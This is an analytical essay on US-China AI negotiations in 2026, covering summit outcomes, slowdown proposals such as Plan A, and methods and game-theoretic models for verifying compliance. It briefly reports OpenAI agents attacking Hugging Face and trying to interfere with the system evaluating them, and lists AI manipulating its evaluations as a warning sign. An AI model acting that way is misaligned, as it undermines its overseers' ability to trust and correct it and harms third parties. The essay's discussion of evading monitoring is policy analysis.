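The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that nuclear weapons should remain under human control. In May 2026, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI.

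Talks began in New York in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that this doesn't fit well with Trump's public statements. That week he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On September 24, hours before receiving Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", and that China took the same position.

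China's official account of the meeting, as reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), gives a different impression. According to that account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and Trump called for closer cooperation on AI. The White House had published no account by the next morning, so China's version is the only source for these remarks.

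At the summit, the United States and China agreed to continue the dialogue and discuss the notification system. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). A few days later, around the time of the White House Accord, Trump turned down calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

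The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had also discussed superintelligence, but they didn't agree on a definition. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened limits on exporting advanced AI chips to China. The two men were still far apart that day, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) indicates.

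Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

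Bessent's description leaves open how much judgment humans must exercise. An officer who approves hundreds of targets a day on a machine's advice is involved in every decision, but may not be exercising much judgment. The understanding is also about how armies use AI, not how fast companies develop it, so both countries could keep to it fully and still race to superintelligence.

### What China has proposed

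Xi's public position is that the two countries should talk about the risks and benefits of AI, prevent its misuse together, and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). None of these requires anyone to slow down. In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. It presents the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate.

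Chinese scholars have made more detailed proposals. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks with Brookings since 2019. In June it published its researchers' ideas in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, wants channels for reporting major AI incidents and joint discussions of safety testing. She worries that as AI systems become more autonomous, a government may mistake a rival's malfunction for an attack. In that case, a phone call could prevent a war even if the two countries were still racing to develop AI.

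Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants to build on the 2024 agreement about nuclear weapons. Britain, France and Russia could join it, and the principle of human control could extend to other strategic weapons. Bessent's account of Shenzhen goes in this direction. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so he wants experts to examine each step in deploying and using nuclear weapons and agree on red lines. He advises against rushing into detailed military talks while trust is so low.

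Neither Xiao nor Sun proposes to slow AI development. Another contributor, Qi Haotian, warns that the United States and China could "win the race but lose security", but he also explains why slowing down would be hard. Neither country is willing to look weak in military AI, he writes, and each wants to use the technology to shift the balance in its favor, which makes the contest worse than an ordinary security dilemma.

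Some Chinese commentators also distrust American motives for seeking AI talks. Asia Times (2026) reports that state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest to fear that China was gaining the upper hand. An American offer to slow down might meet the same suspicion.

### What a deal could contain

Proposals range from sharing information about accidents to putting the world's most powerful computers under international control:

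| Design | Main American sacrifice | Main Chinese sacrifice | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cooperation | Some secrecy about accidents | Some secrecy about accidents | None |
| Warning signs with agreed brakes | Freedom to continue past a danger point | Freedom to continue past a danger point | Slows AI only when a warning sign appears |
| Plan A | Its lead, and the secrecy of its algorithms | Secrecy about its data centers, and open release of its best models | A pause, then slower joint progress |
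| Moratorium | The chance to build superintelligence first | The chance to catch up | Stops frontier development |
| Joint project | National control of its strongest AI | National control of its strongest AI | Depends on the joint body |

Cooperation on safety is the easiest kind to start. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that the United States can benefit from it without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. An AI-enabled cyberattack can spread through software that both countries use, so each has an interest in containing the other's accidents. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), which calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel", thinks each country's progress on safety matters far more than a common set of rules, because even the leading scientists don't know how to keep more powerful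 AI safe. But better safety methods don't necessarily end a race. In Gan's model of three labs, safety work made speed less dangerous, so the labs went faster.

Amodei described a path from small agreements to larger ones when he addressed the UN Security Council in September. Countries would start with something everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to check that others were keeping their promises, and after that a global alert system.

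### Agreeing when to brake

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to run Israel's authority against money laundering, would leave the general speed of AI alone. In an essay for Fortune, Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries agree in advance on signs that AI is becoming dangerous faster than safeguards can keep up. When a sign appears, both would slow or pause specified kinds of development. Her examples include:

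- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research by itself
- more sophisticated attempts by AI to manipulate its evaluations
- sharp progress toward dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in computing power
- development practices that make it harder for people to see what AI is doing.

Wagman thinks a brake is more realistic than a permanent speed limit, because the two governments disagree about surveillance, censorship and military power but would both lose from a catastrophe. A brake also requires no sacrifice until someone has to use it. The American think tank IFP has a similar "if-then" proposal, in which companies that pass a threshold for automated AI research would be encouraged to move compute and staff to other work, such as new applications.

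The thresholds would have to be exact. Two of Wagman's signs have arguably appeared already, since AI is helping to build its successors and, during the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. But a government that wanted to keep going could say that the growth wasn't rapid enough or the manipulation wasn't sophisticated enough.

The two countries would also have to agree on who must stop. Suppose the limit is AI doing 80% of a company's research, and American companies reach it a year before Chinese ones. If only companies that have reached the limit must stop, the Americans wait for a year while China catches up. If everyone must stop at once, China has to stop while it is a year behind. Wagman's approach postpones the argument over who leads until the first warning sign, when both sides may be more frightened but will have less time to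 negotiate.

### Plan A

The most detailed plan for a slowdown is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 that describes what its creators think governments should do. Without a deal, superintelligence arrives in 2030 in the scenario. With the deal, which they call Plan A, it arrives in 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), and *A short summary of AI 2040* adds others. The main steps are these:

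1. The United States and China declare their AI computing power, take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. The AI Futures Project thinks they could find about 98.5% of them.
2. Every country pauses new training runs while negotiators work out the rest. Companies can keep running the models they have.
3. The chips go to registered data centers, where each country's auditors can check what the other is doing.
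4. Training resumes under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Frontier companies must reveal their algorithms, but they keep their models' weights private.
5. In the mid-2030s, development stops at about the level of the most brilliant people. Companies run these systems in secure data centers and use them to solve alignment before anyone builds superintelligence.

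The deal would also put part of each country's computing power within the other's reach. In the scenario, China builds its new data centers in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese computers, and China would destroy them rather than hand them over. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. Neither side could use its new data centers to win the race that followed.

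The arrangement is ingenious, but it has to work the first time. If the destruction failed, the countries would resume racing with far more computing power than they had before the deal. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project accepts that the extra data centers are a good idea only if verification and destruction are both reliable, and if building more capable AI quickly brings large benefits.

A moratorium would avoid that danger by preventing the buildup. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computation used in any training run and forbids research likely to bring superintelligence closer. People could still use existing AI. The AI Futures Project calls a full pause "Plan S" and has some sympathy for it. Its members would prefer it if an agreement would last and if more capable AI would do little for safety research. They favor Plan A because they expect even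 a well-run pause to collapse within a decade or so, and they would rather spend that time using better AI to solve alignment.

The AI Futures Project doesn't predict that governments will adopt Plan A, but considers it "plausible enough to aim for".

### A joint project and the Baruch Plan

Governments could go further and put the most powerful AI under one international body, as Good imagined in 1962. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. At first, it would make decisions roughly as the European Coal and Steel Community did in the 1950s, when France, West Germany and four other countries placed the industries they needed for war under a common authority. No country could then use the pooled computers to race ahead on its own. But the members would have to agree on who runs the project, and whoever controlled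 it would have enormous power.

The United States tried something similar with nuclear energy in 1946, when it was the only country with the bomb. Its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. Inspectors would check for secret work, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were in place.

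The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with countries banning and destroying the bombs before discussing controls. It also refused to give up its veto. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Baruch's terms would have required the Soviet Union to stop its nuclear program and open its territory while the United States still had its bombs. Even if the Americans later destroyed their bombs, they would still know how to build more. Stalin was determined to get a bomb and might have refused any terms, but the order of the steps gave him a good reason to refuse. A joint AI project would raise the same problem if China had to open its data centers before American companies shared their algorithms. However, the gap between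 the United States and China is narrower than the one between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1946, since both countries already have advanced AI.

### Why the follower might refuse

A freeze favors the country that is ahead. An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100, and that in a race the United States can expect to get 80 and China 20. Suppose also that racing carries a 10% chance of a disaster that destroys these benefits and does a further 100 of harm to each country. The expected value of racing is then 62 for the United States and 8 for China.

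Suppose that a freeze would remove the danger but make the American lead permanent, leaving the United States with 95 and China with 5. China would refuse because it gets 8 from racing, even though the freeze would raise the combined value from 70 to 100. China would agree if the United States gave up enough to raise China's share above 8, and the United States would still do better than by racing as long as that share stayed below 38.

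How much the United States and China can gain from a deal depends on the chance of disaster. If it is above 12.5%, racing is worth less than 5 to China, which should accept the freeze as it stands. If it is only 1%, racing is worth 78.2 to the United States and 18.8 to China. The two countries then have just 3 points to gain from a deal, and could easily fail to agree on how to divide them. Negotiators who think the danger is small may therefore fail to reach a deal, however good the inspections are.

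Plan A offers China a large concession, and Alexander argues that China should welcome what amounts to an enforced tie because it is losing the race. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that would attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as "technologically enforced containment".

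The example suggests that some division could satisfy both, but a concession in AI is hard to take back. If American companies revealed their algorithms and China then left the deal, China would start the next race from a better position. The United States would therefore want to make its concessions slowly, while China would want them early, much as the Soviet Union did in 1946.

China, as the follower, also has a historical reason for caution. Mark Beall, who urges American conservatives to support an AI deal in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, reminded a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had gradually learned to cooperate on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

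China might mind a freeze less if it cares more about using AI than about having the best model. Lu Chuanying writes in the Tsinghua collection that China's strategy documents don't explicitly mention AGI and concentrate on spreading AI through industry and public services. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* similarly finds that China treats AI as a means rather than an end. Such a country would give up relatively little in a deal that limited frontier training but left factories free to use AI. Chinese leaders could still object to a permanent American lead, especially in military AI.

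### The threat of throttling

The alternative to compensating the follower is to make racing less attractive. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, by Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026), argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. The subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests an exchange in which the United States would hold off from throttling China if China agreed to slow down with it.

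Restricting trade could change China's choice in the example. If refusing the freeze brought a trade penalty of 4, racing would be worth 4 to China instead of 8, and the freeze, at 5, would become the better option. But the penalty might also lower the United States' payoff by 4. In that case, once China had refused, the United States would get 62 by racing without the penalty and 58 by racing with it, so China might guess that the threat is a bluff.

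A threat to cut off chips is more believable because it also slows the rival down. Suppose the cutoff raises the American share of the benefits from 80 to 90. Racing is then worth 71 to the United States, or 67 after the trade losses, which is still more than 62, so the United States would have good reason to carry out the threat. For the same reason, China may doubt that the United States would stop restricting chips after a deal, and an offer to relax controls would do little to reassure it if the next administration could restore them.

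Recent American policy doesn't make the threat more convincing. According to The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025), fear of disrupted trade had already led Washington to allow more chip sales in exchange for little. Washington then imposed the tighter limits just before Shenzhen, where the two leaders also agreed to maintain a trade truce that expires in January. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes a choice between bargaining with technology controls and enforcing them firmly, and predicts that the United States will end up somewhere in between. Throttling for pacing needs some of both, since China has to believe that the United States would enforce the controls and that it would give them up.

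It is also unclear how much China needs the chips. The National Interest article says China doesn't want the ones on offer, but Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests in September. Chinese commentators say more restrictions will only push their companies to become self-sufficient, according to Asia Times. If they are right, the threat will weaken each year. A country that signs under pressure also has more reason to cheat or leave once it no longer needs American technology.

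### Who else would have to join?

A deal could begin with two governments, but it would soon need others. Alexander points out that only a few companies, including Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The most important of these factories belong to Taiwan's TSMC. He thinks controlling the supply would be easy because every such factory is in the United States, China or a country that depends heavily on one of them. That seems optimistic, because Taiwan has its own interest in any bargain between Washington and Beijing, and chip companies would be giving up sales. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the idea of a slowdown two days before Amodei's September essay.

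Countries without frontier AI could still obstruct a deal by hosting unregistered data centers. Plan A would offer them data centers, access to the shared AI and part of the wealth it creates, but not a full vote. Some may want more. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organization, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Sun also insists that cooperation between China and the United States shouldn't become a "G2" that governs everyone else.

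Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case because nobody can recall them after their release. Plan A would keep the weights of frontier models private, partly because a hidden project could use them to start an intelligence explosion. In *AI 2040*'s default scenario, superintelligence arrives only two months after AI outperforms the top human experts.

This rule would hurt China more than the United States, because open models are central to China's appeal abroad. Open models also have defenders outside China. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, the safeguards on closed American models blocked his team from using them for defense. The team turned to an open Chinese model instead. Delangue thinks the greater danger is that a few companies and countries will control AI.

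### What domestic politics allow

Trump's refusals are the most obvious obstacle, but his position has changed several times in a few months. Sun thinks Trump's wish to be seen as a peace president could help the two countries build on their nuclear agreement. Beall's article shows that some conservatives would support a deal with China if it looked like a victory for Trump.

The AI Futures Project expects the leading AI companies to strongly oppose Plan A because it would take away power they would otherwise gain. Yet the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's call for pacing. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down before and would do so again. None of them has endorsed terms as demanding as opening their algorithms to Chinese competitors.

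American voters may be more willing to go slowly. In a Gallup poll in spring 2025, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. The accidents and warnings of 2026 may have increased support since then. But the poll asked about rules at home, and people who support those might think differently about a deal that let China catch up.

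A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. A president could sign a less formal agreement alone, but the next president could abandon it just as easily. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was one such agreement, and Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Chinese negotiators would have to consider that risk before opening their data centers to American inspectors.

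## Could each side detect cheating in time?

Asked whether the United States would consider pausing frontier AI, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes this answer as an example of the assurance dilemma, in which two rivals may both want an agreement but be unable to tell whether the other side is keeping it. Verification has to be quick, because if one country secretly resumes development, the other has only a limited time to act (the response window) before the secret advance becomes decisive.

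Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three tasks. Inspectors have to check that known data centers obey the rules, that new chips go only to known data centers, and that nobody has a hidden stock of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the third task to become impossible first. Better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, and small sites are harder to find. The main methods compare as follows:

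| Method | What it could catch | What it would miss | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | New chips that go missing | Chips sold before tracking began | Partly; sales records exist, but no joint register |
| Satellite images | Data centers above about 10 megawatts | Small or well-hidden sites | Yes |
| Data from the power grid | Unexplained loads that run day and night | Sites that generate their own power | Partly; utilities already find other hidden loads |
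| Power meters at data centers | Training at a site declared for other work | What the model is learning | Only in simulations |
| Inspectors inside companies | Forbidden research at declared sites | Undeclared sites | Yes, if governments admit them |
| Records of training runs | False claims about a declared run | Work that nobody declared | Partly; companies keep logs but could forge them |
| Whistleblowers | Any violation that many people know about | Small, loyal teams | Yes, but unreliably |

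### Finding chips and data centers

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. Production depends on TSMC's factories, three makers of fast memory, and the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the machines that print the chips' smallest features. Governments could record each chip's path from the factory to the data center and halt production at any factory that refused to cooperate.

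Older chips are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, though around a million chips might stay unaccounted for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips use about 130 megawatts. A million would therefore use about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. That would be hard to hide at a single site, but easier if the chips were spread across many.

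Satellites can find large sites without the other country's permission. A data center with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program that classifies satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. A data center with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore treats satellite images as one layer of verification among several.

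These results are for data centers that nobody tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined state could conceal 10,000 chips, or even 100,000, though the larger number would be difficult. This gap is serious because even tens of thousands of chips could train a very powerful model. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculates that about 20,000 H100s running for two years could train a model using 10²⁷ operations, roughly a hundred times as many as the most powerful models of 2024 needed.

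Smaller sites may still show up in electricity data. A draft treaty from MIRI researchers would let anyone own as many as 16 H100 chips without registering them. Parshall estimates that a cluster of that size, with its cooling, uses as much electricity as 20 American households. It also runs day and night, while a typical business's peak use is about twice its average. A cluster with its own meter would therefore stand out.

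Utilities have searched for similar loads before. Illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia once stole about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, at sites that each used roughly as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The utility compared the electricity it supplied with what it billed, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

A cluster that shares a meter with a much larger user wouldn't stand out in this way, so inspectors would have to visit likely sites. In many of Parshall's scenarios, they would need to make about 30,000 visits, roughly as many as American workplace safety inspectors make each year. The estimate covers only sites in the United States that are connected to the grid. American officials would also need similar data from China, and some way to tell whether it was genuine.

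### Checking work at declared sites

Finding a data center doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a power meter that the operator can't tamper with. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Serving customers produces a less regular pattern.

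In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they tried hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but with a full day of data they still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small tests, training with this disguise also needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real data center, where other machines with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

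A meter also can't show whether a company is training a medical model or a successor to its best general one, so inspectors need records. A company could save copies of a model at intervals during training, along with the data and code, and inspectors could repeat parts of the run on computers they trust. If the results matched, the records would probably be genuine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also considers chips that log their own activity and devices that intercept data passing between chips. It concludes that a determined state could probably get around all of these technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

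AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could already place inspectors inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors could read code, messages and experiment logs, but not change anything, and could question employees and watch them work. They could then enforce detailed rules that cannot be checked by measuring power use, such as a ban on research that AI conducts by itself.

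This is the strongest case that verification could begin now, because companies already keep most of these records. It doesn't solve the problem of secret projects elsewhere. Inspectors would also struggle to read everything that thousands of AI agents produce. The AI Frontiers essay suggests using AI to search the logs, but the inspectors would then have to trust that AI.

### Whistleblowers

A large secret project needs many people to keep quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programs, interviews and espionage are the ways to detect cheating that need the least preparation.

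Money can encourage people to report violations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reports that three people who exposed the misuse of customers' funds at the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million in rewards. But an engineer who reports a secret government project to foreign inspectors risks far more than a banker does. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors meet employees regularly and in person, which would make it harder for a government to cut off contact. A state could respond by choosing a small team and watching it closely. Such a team could accomplish more as AI does more of the research.

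Combining several weak methods can make detection likely if they fail for different reasons. Four independent methods that each had a 50% chance of exposing a project would together have a 94% chance. The true figure would be lower, because a state careful enough to hide a building from satellites would probably also choose its staff carefully.

### Does proof of compliance expose too much?

More inspection makes cheating easier to detect, but it can also reveal information that helps an enemy plan an attack. An inspector who confirms that a base has no forbidden missiles also learns which missiles it does have, and where. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this problem is the main reason arms control is so rare. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to show that each side is complying would also reveal too much to be safe, so the rivals keep arming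 even though both would save money by stopping.

Katzke and Futerman accept this argument for AI in general, because military and civilian systems are hard to tell apart and both will be everywhere. They think superintelligence is different because developing it would require the largest data centers, which are easy to distinguish from most civilian uses of AI, and because no economy would depend on a system that doesn't exist yet. States could keep military AI out of the buildings where companies train frontier models, so that inspectors would see few military secrets. Katzke and Futerman add that the danger is great enough to justify some exposure.

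Their reply works best for a simple limit on large training runs. Rules about AI research would require inspectors to see code and experiments, the secrets companies most want to protect. The AI Frontiers essay answers that China could steal most of these secrets anyway. That may be true, but it would also give American companies a reason to improve their security rather than admit inspectors.

### Lessons from nuclear and biological weapons

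The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Its inspectors measure the material, install tamper-evident cameras, and compare buildings with their plans. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) puts the agency's target at about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion.

The inspectors have had more trouble with secret sites. In the 1980s Iraq worked on enriching uranium for a bomb while the IAEA regularly visited its declared facilities. The full extent of the program emerged only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Governments then agreed to give the IAEA wider powers to look for undeclared work, but Baker and colleagues note that it has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than from its own inspections.

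Rivals can also develop verification methods together before they have a treaty. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), this Joint Verification Experiment helped advance arms control agreements. The United States and China have no equivalent for AI. In August, IFP was still recommending that they use their new dialogue to prepare verification measures.

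Without inspections, a country can secretly break a treaty on a large scale, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, then built the largest biological weapons program in history, which employed tens of thousands of people and worked on smallpox, plague and anthrax. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

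The United States suspected that the Soviet Union was cheating but couldn't prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the program's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. Ken Alibek, another senior scientist who left, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, American compliance did little to reassure him.

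Frontier AI falls between these cases. Like nuclear weapons, it needs large, specialized equipment, but that equipment also has peaceful uses, as a vaccine laboratory does. The bigger difference is how quickly cheating must be detected. Western governments had no well-placed defector until 14 years after the convention took effect, while under an AI agreement they might have less than one year to detect cheating.

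### How long would a country have?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates this response window with the takeoff model he also used to study competing labs. In the model, one country leads another by six months. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for learning from the leader. At first, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, rather than six, because it has less and less to learn as the gap closes. In a simplified version where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the time is

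catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / δ.

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is how much diffusion contributes at the start compared with the follower's own research. If δ is 13.3% and *u* is 3.9, the follower catches up in about 12 months.

Now suppose both countries agree to pause. Neither AI improves, so the visible gap between them stays the same, but each country keeps adding chips. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model of competing labs, research capacity doubles every year. The longer the follower waits before secretly resuming work, the more compute it has and the sooner it catches up with the leader. If it complies for 24 months first, it could catch up in 5.74 months.

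### When would the agreement fail?

Gan then asks whether both countries would still want the agreement. In his example, an agreement that holds is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1, and a successful secret advance is worth 3.2. If a country discovers the other's advance in time, it restarts its own program, and both end up with 1. A country should therefore expect to gain less from cheating than from keeping the agreement if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%.

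That is an easy standard at first. Monitoring that takes 31 months on average to uncover a violation has a 32% chance of doing so within 12 months. But as the response window shrinks, the monitoring has to work faster, which costs more:

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Average detection time needed | Cost of monitoring to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months | 0.86 |
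| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 1.80 |

The agreement is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. The cost reaches that limit at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for monitoring.

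A 32% chance of detection removes the incentive to cheat, but if a country cheats anyway, its secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, a 90% chance of detection within the first 12 months, similar to the IAEA's target, would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it.

Gan calculates how other conditions would change the date, for a pause planned to last 36 months:

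| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

In Gan's simulations, matched safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by about a third. He applies that cut to the assumed 10% risk under an agreement, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and the countries willing to pay more for monitoring, so they can manage with a response window of 5.44 months. Inspectors would have to verify the safety research too, but those already in the laboratories could do much of that work.

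The 31.8-month limit for cheaper monitoring is different because, by then, too little of the pause remains for a cheating follower to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule.

### Why equal rivals have less time

A follower that depends on the leader's discoveries slows down when the leader stops, but one with strong research of its own doesn't. If the follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could at least begin.

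If the two countries have equally capable AI, either can take the lead as soon as it cheats, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead isn't decisive. The agreement holds until month 12.4 if a country needs the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, but never holds if six months is enough.

China would be more willing to sign an agreement that let it catch up, but catching up would shorten the time each side had to respond to cheating.

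### What happens if only one country slows down?

Gan also considers a leader that pauses while the follower keeps racing. When both countries race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. If the leader pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29%, almost as low as the 27% if both pause for that long. The leader can't pause for longer without being overtaken, but both countries together can pause for 24 months, which lowers the chance to 7%.

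Other ways of slowing down unilaterally can backfire. A limit on monthly risk lowers the danger posed by the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but raises the global danger from 80% to 97%. Making researchers wait before they use new models in their work raises the global danger to 87%. Both rules slow the leader most when AI is already very capable, which gives the follower time to catch up, and the world then has two dangerous programs at once. The AI Futures Project counted this late slowdown in favor of a risk limit, but it is a drawback if a foreign rival keeps racing.

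A fixed limit on research spreads the delay more evenly. If the leader uses 5% of its compute for capability research and 25% for safety, the global danger falls to 41%.

These results assume that the danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff period, perhaps because that country can then protect everyone from the other's AI. If the danger continues until both countries finish, the chance of catastrophe is 99% in a race and 94% if the leader pauses for 12 months. It is 99% with the risk ceiling and 97% with the waiting rule, so these measures no longer increase the risk but hardly reduce it. Even if both countries pause for 24 months, the chance is 79%, mainly because the follower does less safety research.

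### Could a five-year pause hold?

Plan A includes a pause from 2035 to 2040. Gan's main example supports an agreement for less than a third of that time. If compute kept doubling every six months, the follower would need about one month to catch up by the end of the fifth year, according to his equations. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause his example supports to about three years.

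The dates depend on invented values for winning, cooperating and monitoring. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, that the leader's own response window stays at 12 months, and that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes its paused AI. The last assumption is especially important because the leader would still complete the takeoff period first, even if the follower cheated from the start and the leader waited the full 36 months. The assumption therefore holds only if a brief lead is valuable to the follower in itself, for example because it allows an attack.

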